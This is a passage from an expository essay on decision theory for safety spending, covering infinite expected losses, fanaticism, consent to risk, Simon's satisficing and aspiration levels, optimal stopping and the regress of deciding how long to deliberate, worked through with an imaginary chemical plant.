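The last row is only an illustration, because a value based on what people pay to avoid small personal risks is a poor measure of the worth of the whole human race and leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Even so, the rule stops. For ordinary accidents, the two assumptions about safety measures lead to nearly the same spending, and an owner could probably ignore the difference. For a catastrophe, her spending can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and she is unlikely to have seen enough catastrophes to know which assumption is right.

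### Infinite losses and the dismal theorem

If the loss is infinite, there is no longer a limit on spending. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss. A plant with a 1 in 2 chance of disaster then has the same expected utility as one with a 1 in a trillion chance, and the owner has no reason to prefer the safer plant. She could break the tie by choosing the lower probability, but she would then be maximising safety, with no stopping point unless a safest option existed.

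Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, run into this problem with safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments that a highly capable AI system is safe enough to release. They observe that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They suggest resolving this with ALARP, the British standard of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer refuse a further measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no finite cost is disproportionate to a reduction in the chance of an infinite loss. ALARP can help only after somebody has judged the harm to be finite, at least roughly, and expected-utility maximisation then has a stopping point too.

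An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. A hazard might have a 1 in 2 chance of costing £2 million, a 1 in 4 chance of costing £4 million, a 1 in 8 chance of costing £8 million, and so on without end. Each possibility adds £1 million to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many of them.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might have this structure. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) contains what he called the dismal theorem, which combines two assumptions. The first is that as people's consumption falls towards zero, each further loss hurts them more, without limit. The second is that scientists, with only a finite amount of data, cannot be sure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. This uncertainty gives extreme outcomes a "fat tail", meaning that their probability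 falls slowly as they get worse.

Suppose that each time consumption falls by another factor of ten, the loss of utility is ten times as large. If each such fall is a hundred times less likely than the one before, its contribution to the expected loss is a tenth as large, and the total is finite. If it is only five times less likely, its contribution is twice as large, and the total has no limit. Under Weitzman's assumptions the total also grows without limit, so society should be willing to give up almost everything it has now to guarantee itself a little more consumption in the future.

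Weitzman did not recommend doing so. He thought one could restore a finite answer by assuming a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, but that the answer would depend heavily on that limit, about which we can learn almost nothing from data. He took the theorem as a warning against confident cost-benefit analyses of climate policy that leave out the extremes.

William Nordhaus, whose climate-policy models were among those criticised, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where there is both a fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and actual societies do not. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011)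 that if there is a limit to how much a further loss of consumption can hurt, willingness to pay is finite, and a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

The critics are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, not from anything known about the climate. That does not fully answer Weitzman, because someone still has to choose the limit. How much the choice matters again depends on how quickly safety measures work. In the plant example, raising the worst possible loss from £200 billion to £16,000 trillion increases the best level of spending by about £11 million under the first formula and about £28 billion under the second.

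### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A finite loss can still dominate a decision that most people think it should not affect. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead promises his victim an enormous reward in return for his wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the mugger can always name a larger reward, and if the victim's utility has no upper limit, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. Threatening a large enough loss would work in the same way. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine a choice.

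Rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas build a chain of gambles. A version about accidents starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that 100 people die, and each step lowers the probability by 1% and multiplies the deaths by ten. Nearly everyone would say the first step makes the prospect worse. If every step does, then the prospect after 2,000 steps is worse than the original, although its probability is only about 2 in a trillion. To resist this conclusion, one must say that at some step a 1% reduction in probability outweighs a tenfold increase in deaths, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

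An owner can adopt a bounded utility function, in which additional deaths count for less and less as the total grows. Her expected loss is then always finite, and the rule always stops. But near the bound, she would hardly care whether an accident killed ten times as many people. She could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but her decision might then depend on whether she described a danger as one risk or as many smaller ones. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that such problems are worse than fanaticism itself, so we should accept fanaticism.

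For most hazards the chain breaks early. After eight steps the imagined accident would kill more people than are now alive, so the argument can continue only by counting future generations or something else of comparable size. The probabilities may also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that an argument for a very small probability may itself be mistaken. If an engineer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but 1 in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, most of the danger probably comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. This suggests that an owner facing a small risk should not dismiss it but should spend her next pound on checking the calculation, though checking has its own cost.

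### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

The plant's formula doesn't include who the 100 people are. They might be shareholders who work there for high wages, or villagers next door who gain nothing from it. The owner's sum is the same in either case, so she stops at £2.30 million.

The standard way of weighing risks is to add up the risks and benefits to everyone and accept the activity if the total benefit is larger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's main objection, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and later in his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), is that a large enough benefit to one person can then justify endangering another. He contrasts this with medicine, where a doctor recommends a risky treatment only if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patient who receives it.

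Consent raises a related difficulty. A worker who accepts a higher wage for a dangerous job has in some sense agreed to the danger, provided she understood it and had other choices. Economists then apply the value they derive from her wage to neighbours who have signed no contract and receive no extra pay. That value may be a fair estimate of what the neighbours would accept, but they have not been asked to agree to the danger.

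One answer is that if an activity's benefits exceed its costs, the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Much of the objection disappears when they do pay, but usually they don't. The villagers may then reasonably say that money they could have received does not make them any safer.

A better answer considers many decisions together. Each of us loses from some risky activities and gains from others, so a society that always chose the larger total benefit could leave nearly everyone safer and richer than one that let each loser object. In a theoretical version of this argument, John Harsanyi reasoned in the 1950s that a person who did not know which position in society she would occupy, and thought each equally likely, would choose the rule with the highest average utility. The argument is persuasive for road safety, where most people are both drivers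 and pedestrians, but much weaker for a village that gets the chemical works, the waste tip and the motorway.

Giving every exposed person a veto would be worse, since driving a car or lighting a fire always endangers somebody who has not agreed to it. Hansson accepts this, so although he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, he allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The villagers may have to live with the works if they share in its benefits and other people run comparable risks for them. The owner's formula omits the question of whether the villagers belong to such a system, but answering it doesn't tell her how much to spend, so she still needs a stopping rule.

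Defenders of expected utility can also build some of these concerns into the utilities. HM Treasury's guide lets officials give extra weight to benefits for people on low incomes, and it counts the distribution of costs and benefits as part of value for money. The choice of unit also affects who gains. Heinzerling objected that counting years of life, as Tengs and Graham did, gives less weight to saving the old and the sick because they have fewer years to lose. Counting each death equally avoids that result. Consent is harder to include, because it concerns how a risk came about and not what happens afterwards. An owner could assign a lower utility to a death that nobody had agreed to risk, but she would then have to put a price on the missing consent, and neither wages nor surveys were designed to supply one.

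## Aspiration levels as a way to end a search

So far the owner of the imaginary plant has known every safety measure she could buy and how much each would reduce the risk. Engineers usually have to look for safer designs, and finding and studying each one takes time and money. At some point they must stop and build something. They can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop, but the level may be too high or too low, and people may change it for bad reasons.

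### A house seller and a hungry animal

In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon described his house seller's procedure day by day. Each morning the seller sets an acceptance price. If any offers that day exceed it, he takes the highest and ends the search. If none does, he keeps the house overnight and sets a new price the next morning. He only has to compare the day's best offer with his acceptance price, not rank all the offers he might receive.

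When an option can have several outcomes, the searcher picks out some outcomes that would clearly be satisfactory and looks for an option that can lead only to those. Simon thought that chess players choose moves in this way. A player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, and plays it without checking whether another move would also win. When Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, out of roughly a trillion trillion legal sequences of sixteen moves.

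A search like this can fail because there may be no satisfactory option. Simon's main remedy was to let the aspiration level change with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an available option will eventually meet it. His other remedy was to keep the level fixed and look for options the searcher had not yet considered. He saw people do this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the probability. Many refused to stick to the listed choices and tried to invent safer ones.

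Simon's 1956 paper applied the idea to an animal looking for food on a mostly bare plain. The animal can see a short distance and can store enough energy for a limited number of moves. It wanders at random until it sees food, then goes to it, eats, and rests until hungry again. It does not compare one heap of food with another or plan a route.

Suppose each move has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing food into view. An animal with reserves for 50 moves will starve before its next meal in about 1 in 200 searches, and one with reserves for 100 moves in about 1 in 38,000. If the chance per move is only 1 in 100, the animal with reserves for 50 moves will starve in about 60% of searches. The safety of the same simple rule therefore depends on how likely each move is to reveal food. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) reproduces a passage from Simon's autobiography in which he compared this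 with evolution, which "only predicts that survivors will be fit enough".

### Calculating the level

A seller who knows how likely each offer is can calculate the best acceptance price. Economists and statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for £100,000, and costs the seller 0.02 to obtain.

If he already has an offer of z, the next one will be higher with probability 1 − z. When it is higher, it will be higher by (1 − z)/2 on average. One more offer therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − z)²/2, and he should keep looking as long as this is more than the cost:

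(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so (1 − z)² = 0.04 and z = 0.8

The seller should take the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five is that high, so on average he will need five offers, at a total cost of 0.10. The offer he accepts will average 0.90, which leaves him with 0.80 after costs. This is the same as his acceptance price, and Simon showed in his appendix why the two must be equal. The best acceptance price is the amount he can expect to end up with if he turns down today's offer and continues. Any other price would lead him to accept offers that are worse than waiting or refuse offers that are better.

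| Acceptance price | Average number of offers | Average offer accepted | Average left after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A seller who sets an aspiration level anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 loses at most about 6% of the best possible result, so a rough guess works nearly as well as the exact level. But a seller who insists on 0.99 will on average spend more on the search than the house is worth.

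In this model the seller's acceptance price stays at 0.8 however long the search has lasted, because ten poor offers in a row do not make the eleventh any worse. The price should fall only if his prospects get worse, for example because of a deadline. Suppose he will receive four free offers, one a day, and must accept the last if he has refused the others. He can expect 0.5 from the last offer, so on the third day he should accept anything above 0.5. Working backwards in the same way gives about 0.63 for the second day and 0.70 for the first. His acceptance price falls every day, but he can work out the whole schedule before the first offer arrives.

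Simon objected that such calculations require "virtually complete information" about how likely each future offer is. A seller without that information sets a high price and adjusts it up or down as offers come in, until he accepts one. Artinger and colleagues describe a well-known problem in which the searcher knows nothing about the options in advance. She sees them in random order, can only rank them against each other, and cannot go back to one she has passed over. She has the best chance of getting the best option if she passes over the first 37% and then takes the first one that beats them all. If she wants a good result on average, and not only the best option, she should start choosing sooner.

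### Two reasons for stopping at the same place

Someone who calculates an acceptance price of 0.8 and someone who simply wants 0.8 will accept the same offers. Schmidtz (1992) argues in *Rationality within Reason* that they still follow different rules, because they have different reasons for stopping and need different information. In his example of a cafeteria line, a satisficing diner takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimising diner may also stop before the end of the line, but only because she thinks looking further isn't worth the trouble.

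Schmidtz writes the optimiser's test as the probability of finding something better, multiplied by the value of finding it, minus the cost of looking. The optimiser stops when the result falls below zero. If "value" means the improvement over what she already has, the test gives the same answer as the house calculation. With an offer of 0.8 in hand, the chance of a better one is 0.2 and the average improvement is 0.1, and 0.2 × 0.1 equals the cost of 0.02. To apply this test, the optimiser has to know something about the options she has not yet seen, while the satisficer only has to know what he wants.

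Schmidtz therefore thinks that people have more reason to satisfice when they know exactly what they are looking for. When they don't, they usually do better to set a time limit and choose the option they like best when it runs out. He adds that someone looking for a house has other goals, and house-hunting takes time from them, so if she wants her whole life to go as well as possible, she will satisfice about many parts of it.

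Schmidtz also says that the less we care about the difference between a satisfactory toothpaste and the best one, the more reason we have to buy the first satisfactory one. (Working out exactly how long to compare toothpastes would take more effort than the choice deserves, and working out how long to spend on that question starts a regress.) Schmidtz's point seems to count against satisficing about anything dangerous, since more people may die with an adequate design than with the best one.

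But the size of that difference depends on the aspiration level. Without safety measures, the imaginary plant has an expected loss of £10 million, so a safer design could be worth up to that much. At a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the expected loss is £10,000, and no further safety improvement can be worth more than that. High stakes are therefore a reason to set a strict level. Once a design meets it, the owner loses little by ending the search.

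### Several goals at once

A plant's design has to be safe, affordable and finished on time. In Simon's 1955 model, a searcher with several goals can set an aspiration level for each and accept the first option that meets them all. The economist Reinhard Selten, at first with Heinz Sauermann, developed this into a theory of how the levels change. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) calls it aspiration adaptation theory. It is meant for goals that the decision-maker cannot trade off against each other at any fixed rate.

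The decision maker starts with a level for each goal and checks whether she can meet them all together. If she can, she tries to raise the level of her most urgent goal by one step. If she can't raise it, she tries the next most urgent goal. She stops when she can meet all her current levels but cannot raise any of them. If she can't meet the levels she started with, she lowers the level of one goal, which Selten calls the retreat variable, until she can.

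Suppose the plant's owner changes her safety level in tenfold steps and her budget in steps of £2 million. The plant's formula gives a cost of £2.30 million for a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, £4.61 million for 1 in 100,000, £6.91 million for 1 in a million and £9.21 million for 1 in 10 million.

| Starting levels | Most urgent goal | Goal that gives way | Where she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 for £8 million | Safety | Not needed | 1 in a million for £8 million |
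| 1 in 10,000 for £8 million | Budget | Not needed | 1 in 10,000 for £4 million |
| 1 in 10 million for £6 million | Safety | Safety | 1 in 100,000 for £6 million |
| 1 in 10 million for £6 million | Safety | Budget | 1 in 10 million for £10 million |

The theory's great attraction is that she never has to say what preventing a death is worth. But her order of urgency has much the same effect as a price. From the same starting point, it determines whether the yearly risk ends up at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. When she starts by aiming for more than she can achieve, the choice of retreat variable determines whether the people at the plant face more risk than she first aimed for or the people paying for it spend more.

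Selten tested the theory by asking people to run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. They knew which decisions affected which results, but not by how much. About 92% of the goal systems they adopted contained more than one goal, and they mostly adjusted one level at a time, as the theory predicts. The most successful participant earned more than 94% of the profit available to someone who knew the exact formulas and optimised. Participants who kept track of short-term profit, product quality and brand awareness tended to do better than those who left one out.

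In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011) found similar behaviour outside Selten's own experiments. They asked nearly 70 people to describe how they would solve two fairly simple optimisation problems, and nearly 100 others to write programs to solve them. They also studied more than 100 negotiations between people. The great majority of people and programs used important parts of Selten's theory, even where they could have calculated the best answer. This supports the theory as a description of how people decide, though people who decide this way may decide badly.

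### What the experiments found

Someone who stops at a good option may be satisficing, or may have looked at every option and misjudged them. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to observe the search. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked people to choose among prizes written as strings of additions and subtractions, which took effort to evaluate. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 prizes, each with three or seven operations. Participants could change their selection at any time and were paid for whatever they had selected at a randomly chosen moment, which gave them a reason to select the best prize they had found so far.

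Most participants worked through the prizes one by one, switched when they found a larger one, and stopped once they had a prize above a certain value. The experimenters used these choices to estimate that value for each kind of list.

| Estimated stopping value | List of 10 prizes | List of 20 prizes | List of 40 prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operations per prize | 9.54 | 11.18 | 15.54 |
| Seven operations per prize | 6.36 | 9.95 | 10.84 |

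People settled for less when the sums were harder, as the optimal-stopping calculation predicts when each further option takes more effort to examine. They also held out for more when the list was longer, which the calculation does not predict. Working out one more sum takes the same effort, and has the same chance of revealing a large prize, whether there are five sums left or thirty. People's aspiration levels evidently depend partly on how many options they can see. In an eye-tracking study by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), people under time pressure were good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at, but their rule for stopping had features of both optimal search and satisficing.

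Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, offers one explanation of where people's aspiration levels fall. He assumes that people notice fewer of their own preferences as a choice becomes more complicated, and that they accept any option if they don't notice a better one. They may therefore find an option satisfactory even though they would prefer another. This explanation fits the results for the harder sums quite well, but those for the longer lists less well.

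These experiments describe what people do without testing how well it works. Artinger and colleagues review several comparisons of simple rules that use aspiration levels with more complicated methods. One rule judges new business ventures by counting their good and bad features and comparing each count with a set level. It classified 83% of ventures correctly, against 79% for a linear statistical model. A test developed for the Bank of England uses up to three questions about a bank, and classifies the bank as vulnerable at once if its leverage ratio is below 4.1%, regardless of its other figures. It predicted which banks were vulnerable better than a standard statistical model did.

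A simple rule can predict better than a complicated model when data are scarce, because it has fewer numbers to estimate and is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. This advantage shrinks as the data grow, and in a comparison across 63 data sets it eventually disappeared. Data on disasters are always scarce, which seems to favour simple rules for safety. However, researchers could test the rules' predictions about ventures and banks only because these fail fairly often. No one can check in the same way which of two rules better identifies a plant with a 1 in a million yearly risk.

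The review's closest example of a falling aspiration level comes from used-car dealers. Nearly all the dealers studied set a high price, kept it for a fixed period, and then kept cutting it, usually by a fixed amount, until the car sold. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut their prices sooner, which suggests that they had adapted the rule to their markets. A dealer who cuts a price too soon loses some money on one car.

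### Satisficing with slot machines

Computer scientists study searches of this kind with the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines whose average payouts the player does not know. A player who wants the highest total payout must keep returning to machines that look inferior, since one of them may have had an unlucky start. As the game goes on, the number of times she must play each inferior machine grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

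*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) changes the player's aim to finding a machine whose average payout exceeds a set level. In some versions she needs only a certain degree of confidence that she has found one, so she can stop exploring after a finite number of plays, which the maximiser can never do.

In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) studied a simple rule for playing the machines. The player scores each machine by subtracting her aspiration level from its average payout so far, then multiplying the result by the number of times she has played it. She always plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose machine A has paid 0.4 on average over seven plays, and machine B has paid 0.6 on average over two.

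| Aspiration level | Score of A | Score of B | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.1 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.2 | B |
| 0.3 | 7 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.7 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 | A |

When no machine has met the aspiration level, the rule favours machines the player has hardly tried. When several have met it, the rule favours those with a longer record, even over one with a better average. An engineer might reasonably do the same with designs, experimenting while every known design falls short and then preferring a well-tested design to a slightly better one with little history.

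Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that the player eventually settles on a satisfactory machine if there is one. Using some approximations that their simulations supported, they also argued that her total loss compared with always playing the best machine stays finite if her aspiration level lies between the average payoffs of the best and second-best machines. But to set it there, she must already know a good deal about the machines. If the level is lower, she may settle on a machine that is only adequate, and her total loss then grows a little with every play. A plant's owner also cannot learn this way, because she cannot build a design repeatedly to find out how often it explodes.

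A high aspiration level can narrow people's search. In the laboratory experiments in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration–Exploitation*, people given a high level stayed with familiar machines more than people given a moderate one, and explored more narrowly when they did explore. If engineers behave the same way, a very strict safety target could lead them to refine a familiar design when they should be looking for a different one.

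### When no design meets the level

Suppose engineers study designs for the plant one at a time, looking for one with a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and the first five all fall short. If the owner follows Simon's main remedy, she lowers her aspiration level. The search is then sure to end, but the people at the plant will run a greater risk because a good design was hard to find.

Five failures may mean very little, because if one design in four meets the level, the first five will all fail in about 24% of searches. If an owner starts out thinking it equally likely that one design in four will pass and that none will, she should still give the first possibility a 19% chance after five failures and a 5% chance after ten. By then she has good evidence that the level is unattainable, but no new evidence about which risks are acceptable, because she has not learned that an accident would kill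 fewer people than she thought or that the plant is worth more.

A house seller can let his level fall more safely, since he bears the loss from a low price himself. Simon observed that economic theory would set a floor at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling and keeping the house. The corresponding limit for the plant is the risk at which running it is no better than not building it, and if no design meets that limit, the owner should give up the project. To find the limit she has to weigh the plant's benefits against its dangers, so the satisficer cannot avoid that comparison altogether. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen et al., 2025) describes a similar pair of reference points in the theory of the firm, the aspiration level and the survival point. When a search goes badly, that is a reason to move the aspiration level but not the survival point.

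Lowering the aspiration level does more harm when each search starts from the level at which the last one ended. If the owner doubles the permitted risk on each of ten successive projects, the risk rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, although no single step looks dramatic. Easy searches could reverse the drift, since Simon's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are plentiful. But he thought upward and downward adjustments would probably not be symmetrical. An owner who pays for stricter safety and saves money from laxer safety has an obvious reason to lower the level more readily than raise it.

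There is some experimental evidence of drift. In another of Selten's experiments, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. They knew that at least one crisis was very likely, but not how many of their investments would fail in it. One group had to set explicit goals, which could include the highest rate of failure that the institution should be able to survive. The other group chose its investments and borrowing without having to set goals. While no crisis came, the second group took more and more risk, but the first group's exposure stayed steadier. Selten's explanation was that people who had to state a goal noticed that they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods. The experiment was a financial game, but its result may also apply to plants, which have long quiet periods too.

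A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance. Ten years without an accident are therefore only slight evidence that a plant is the safer kind, and they give its owner almost no reason to relax.

She has better reason to lower the level when delay is dangerous. Suppose the new plant will replace an old one that exposes the same 100 people to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If she installs a design with a risk of 1 in 10,000 now, she can expect 0.5 deaths over the next 50 years. If she waits for a design with a risk of 1 in a million, she can expect about 0.1 deaths for each year the old plant keeps running, and very few after that. Assuming she can replace the plant only once, waiting saves lives only if the better design arrives within about five years. Like the seller with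 a deadline, she can work out before the search begins when she should accept less. This argument does not apply to an empty site, where there is no old plant.

The case for letting the aspiration level rise is stronger. Schmidtz describes a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes and concludes that she had been too pessimistic about the neighbourhood. She may then raise her level and keep looking. Similarly, if the first design the engineers study is a hundred times safer than the level requires, the owner has learned that safety is cheaper than she thought, and it may be worth asking for more next time.

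If the level can't fall, a search that finds no satisfactory option needs another stopping rule. Schmidtz points out that a searcher can stop when she finds a satisfactory option or when her time runs out, whichever comes first. A house-hunter whose time runs out takes the best house she has seen. The plant's owner can set a time limit too, but if it expires before any design has met the level, she should extend the budget, look for a different kind of design, or leave the plant unbuilt.

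## The regress of deciding how long to deliberate

An owner who puts a time limit on her search has to choose the limit, and may choose it badly. To maximise expected utility, she should keep studying designs as long as another week of study is worth more than it costs. The house seller could work this out because he knew his odds and his costs, but the owner doesn't know what another week would reveal. She could investigate that too, but she would then have to decide how long to spend on it.

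### A study to decide whether to do a study

Suppose a supplier offers the owner of the imaginary plant a sprinkler system for £1 million. Her engineers don't know whether water would put out a fire in the plant's chemicals, so they think the system is equally likely to prevent £3 million of expected loss or none. On average it would prevent £1.5 million, so she should buy it.

A consultant then offers to test the chemicals for £200,000. If the test shows that the sprinklers are useless, the owner saves £1 million. A test that was sure to succeed would be worth £500,000 to her, but this one has only an even chance of producing a result, so it is worth £250,000. For £20,000, a second consultant would find out beforehand whether the test can succeed. That gives the owner an even chance of saving the £200,000, which is worth £100,000. Someone could then check whether the second consultant is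 reliable.

| Proposal | Price | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | £1 million | £1.5 million |
| Test of the chemicals | £200,000 | £250,000 |
| Study of whether the test can succeed | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Review of that study | £2,000 | At most £20,000 |

The problem is that every figure in the last column depends on somebody's estimate of a probability, and a better estimate requires more work. Wherever the owner stops, she will be relying on an estimate she has not checked. The expense isn't really the problem, because if each check cost a tenth as much as the one before, an endless series of them would cost only about £222,222.

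Her mistakes cost less as she goes down the table if she goes ahead with a study when in doubt. The review can then save her at most £20,000, the price of a wasted study. If she skips studies when in doubt, she may lose much more, since a study can be worth many times its price.

### Why maximising may never settle on a method

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a similar puzzle in 1967, in a passage that *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes at the start. Expected-utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Someone who bets on a remote digit of pi must therefore calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

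An obvious way to allow for the resources a calculation uses is to subtract their value from the benefit of the decision. But working out whether the calculation was worth doing is a second calculation, which uses resources of its own. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), Philippe Mongin credits the economist Sidney Winter with first raising this difficulty in the debate about bounded rationality, in a 1975 paper on the theory of the firm. Winter wrote of an "optimization which takes account of its own cost". Mongin and Bernard Walliser published one of the few systematic treatments in 1988. They also considered a harder version, in which a maximiser may find that another method, such as satisficing, would serve her better, and that method may in turn be replaced by another.

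Mongin's later paper gives a simpler example, in which a firm employs programmers to calculate its most profitable level of output. The calculation leaves out the programmers' wages, and once the firm includes them, a different level of output may be best. But the new calculation also takes work, and it leaves out the cost of that work.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a theory of intelligent action is absurd if it leads to an infinite regress. Mongin disagrees, because a regress is harmless if adding higher levels of deliberation eventually stops changing the decision. He then shows that the regress of maximising may not meet this condition.

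A company that owns many plants illustrates his argument. If a plant's yearly risk without safety measures is 1 in 1,000, the best sum to spend is £2.30 million, and if the risk is 1 in 100, it is £4.61 million. The company could give every manager a rule that lists the best sum for each level of risk. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to apply if it contains more different decisions, so it is cheaper to tell a manager whose plant has the lower risk to spend £2.30 million. Head office then needs a rule for matching instructions to plants. That rule also contains many decisions, so a fixed instruction to head office would be cheaper still, but somebody has to choose that instruction. On this assumption, Mongin proves that the regress never settles unless the original rule gave every plant the same sum.

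However far the regress goes, the manager of the first plant still spends £2.30 million, and only the company's way of arriving at that sum keeps changing. The argument depends on the same facts affecting the cost of every level, and Mongin acknowledges that the regress could behave quite differently if they did not. He calls his case an argument, not an impossibility theorem. It challenges the claim that maximising is always rational, but it doesn't show that a maximiser's regress can never end.

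### Lipman's complete list of options

Lipman set out to show that the regress can end. In his example, a person chooses between $100 and a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can read the number, so in one sense she knows what the prize is worth, but she hasn't worked it out. Lipman treats her as uncertain whether the number is prime, although only one answer is logically possible.

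She now has more than two options, because she could test the number before choosing. She may not know how long a test takes or whether her calculator can do it, so she could also buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Software can now test such a number almost instantly, but she may not know that. Each option added to her list brings new uncertainty, which there may be further ways to resolve. Lipman asks whether the list can ever be complete, so that it already includes every way of resolving her uncertainty about the options on it.

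Lipman builds the list of options in levels. The first level contains the prizes, the second contains ways of choosing between them, the third contains ways of choosing between those, and so on. Even infinitely many levels may not be enough. A person might plan to do a calculation from the second level, then one from the third, then one from the fourth, without ever stopping, and no single level contains that plan. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the numbered ones, then another after that, and continues "transfinitely", which means counting positions beyond an infinite sequence. He proved that new options eventually stop appearing, as long as there is some limit on how many of the person's uncertainties a single calculation can address.

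Once the list is complete, the person can only choose from it. The list already includes the options of testing the number first and of spending an hour considering whether to test it. Lipman asks why she would choose anything other than the option that seems best to her. He concludes that economists can assume without contradiction that a person of limited ability uses the best decision procedure, as long as "best" means what seems best to her.

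The decision-maker doesn't have to go through the levels herself; the economist does that to describe her choice. Lipman also takes her perceptions as given and accepts that they may be "seriously flawed". His proof shows that a complete list exists, but not how to write one down for any actual person. Even on the complete list, no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

This answers the charge that economists contradict themselves, but it doesn't help the plant's owner decide what to do. Suppose she wrongly believes that testing the chemicals would waste money and that thinking about it longer would waste time. She then chooses the option that seems best to her, as Lipman assumes, and may install useless sprinklers throughout the plant.

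### Stopping without an answer to every higher question

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that the longer such a list becomes, the less it resembles any problem that a person with a limited mind could face. He prefers to treat the levels separately. Whether to buy the sprinklers is one decision, whether to test the chemicals is another, and whether to study the test is a third. A choice is rational if it has the highest expected utility among the options at its own level. The owner can therefore be right to buy the sprinklers even if she never considered how long to think about them. She faces only the levels at which she can act, probably the first few. Even if she could think about a twelfth level, doing nothing there might be best.

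On this view, a rational way of deciding can lead to an irrational decision. Suppose an engineer uses a rule of thumb that saves time and is nearly always right, but it leads him to reject a cheap valve even though he has figures showing that it is worth buying. According to Thorstad, he was rational to use the rule and irrational to reject the valve. This avoids the paradox in the economist Frank Knight's 1921 remark that, when thinking is not worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

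Thorstad explains what makes an amount of deliberation right, but not how the owner can recognise that amount. She should test the chemicals if doing so has the highest expected utility, but she needs the estimates in the table to know whether it does. Thorstad describes a popular view on which people monitor their thinking mostly through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is wrong. Such feelings may work well for familiar problems, but they are less likely to help an engineer notice a kind of accident that nobody has imagined.

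Harris (2021) offers simpler advice in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*. The owner can buy the sprinklers, refuse them or think for longer, and she should do whichever seems best to her now. If she thinks for longer, she will face the same three options afterwards. Harris gives the example of someone who notices a five-cent coin on the way to an important meeting. Thinking about whether to pick it up can't gain him more than five cents, so he shouldn't think about it for long. An official choosing an environmental policy that will affect millions of people should think for much longer.

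Harris focuses mainly on a related regress, which begins when people doubt which rule they ought to follow. An owner who can't decide between satisficing and maximising needs a rule for choosing between them, and may then doubt that rule too. Trammell (2021) proved that under certain conditions this regress converges on a definite value for each option. Harris replies that nobody should have to calculate where it converges before deciding whether to pick up a coin. His own advice, to do what seems best now, is much easier to follow, but what seems best depends on how carefully the owner has already thought, so a careless owner will see little need to think further.

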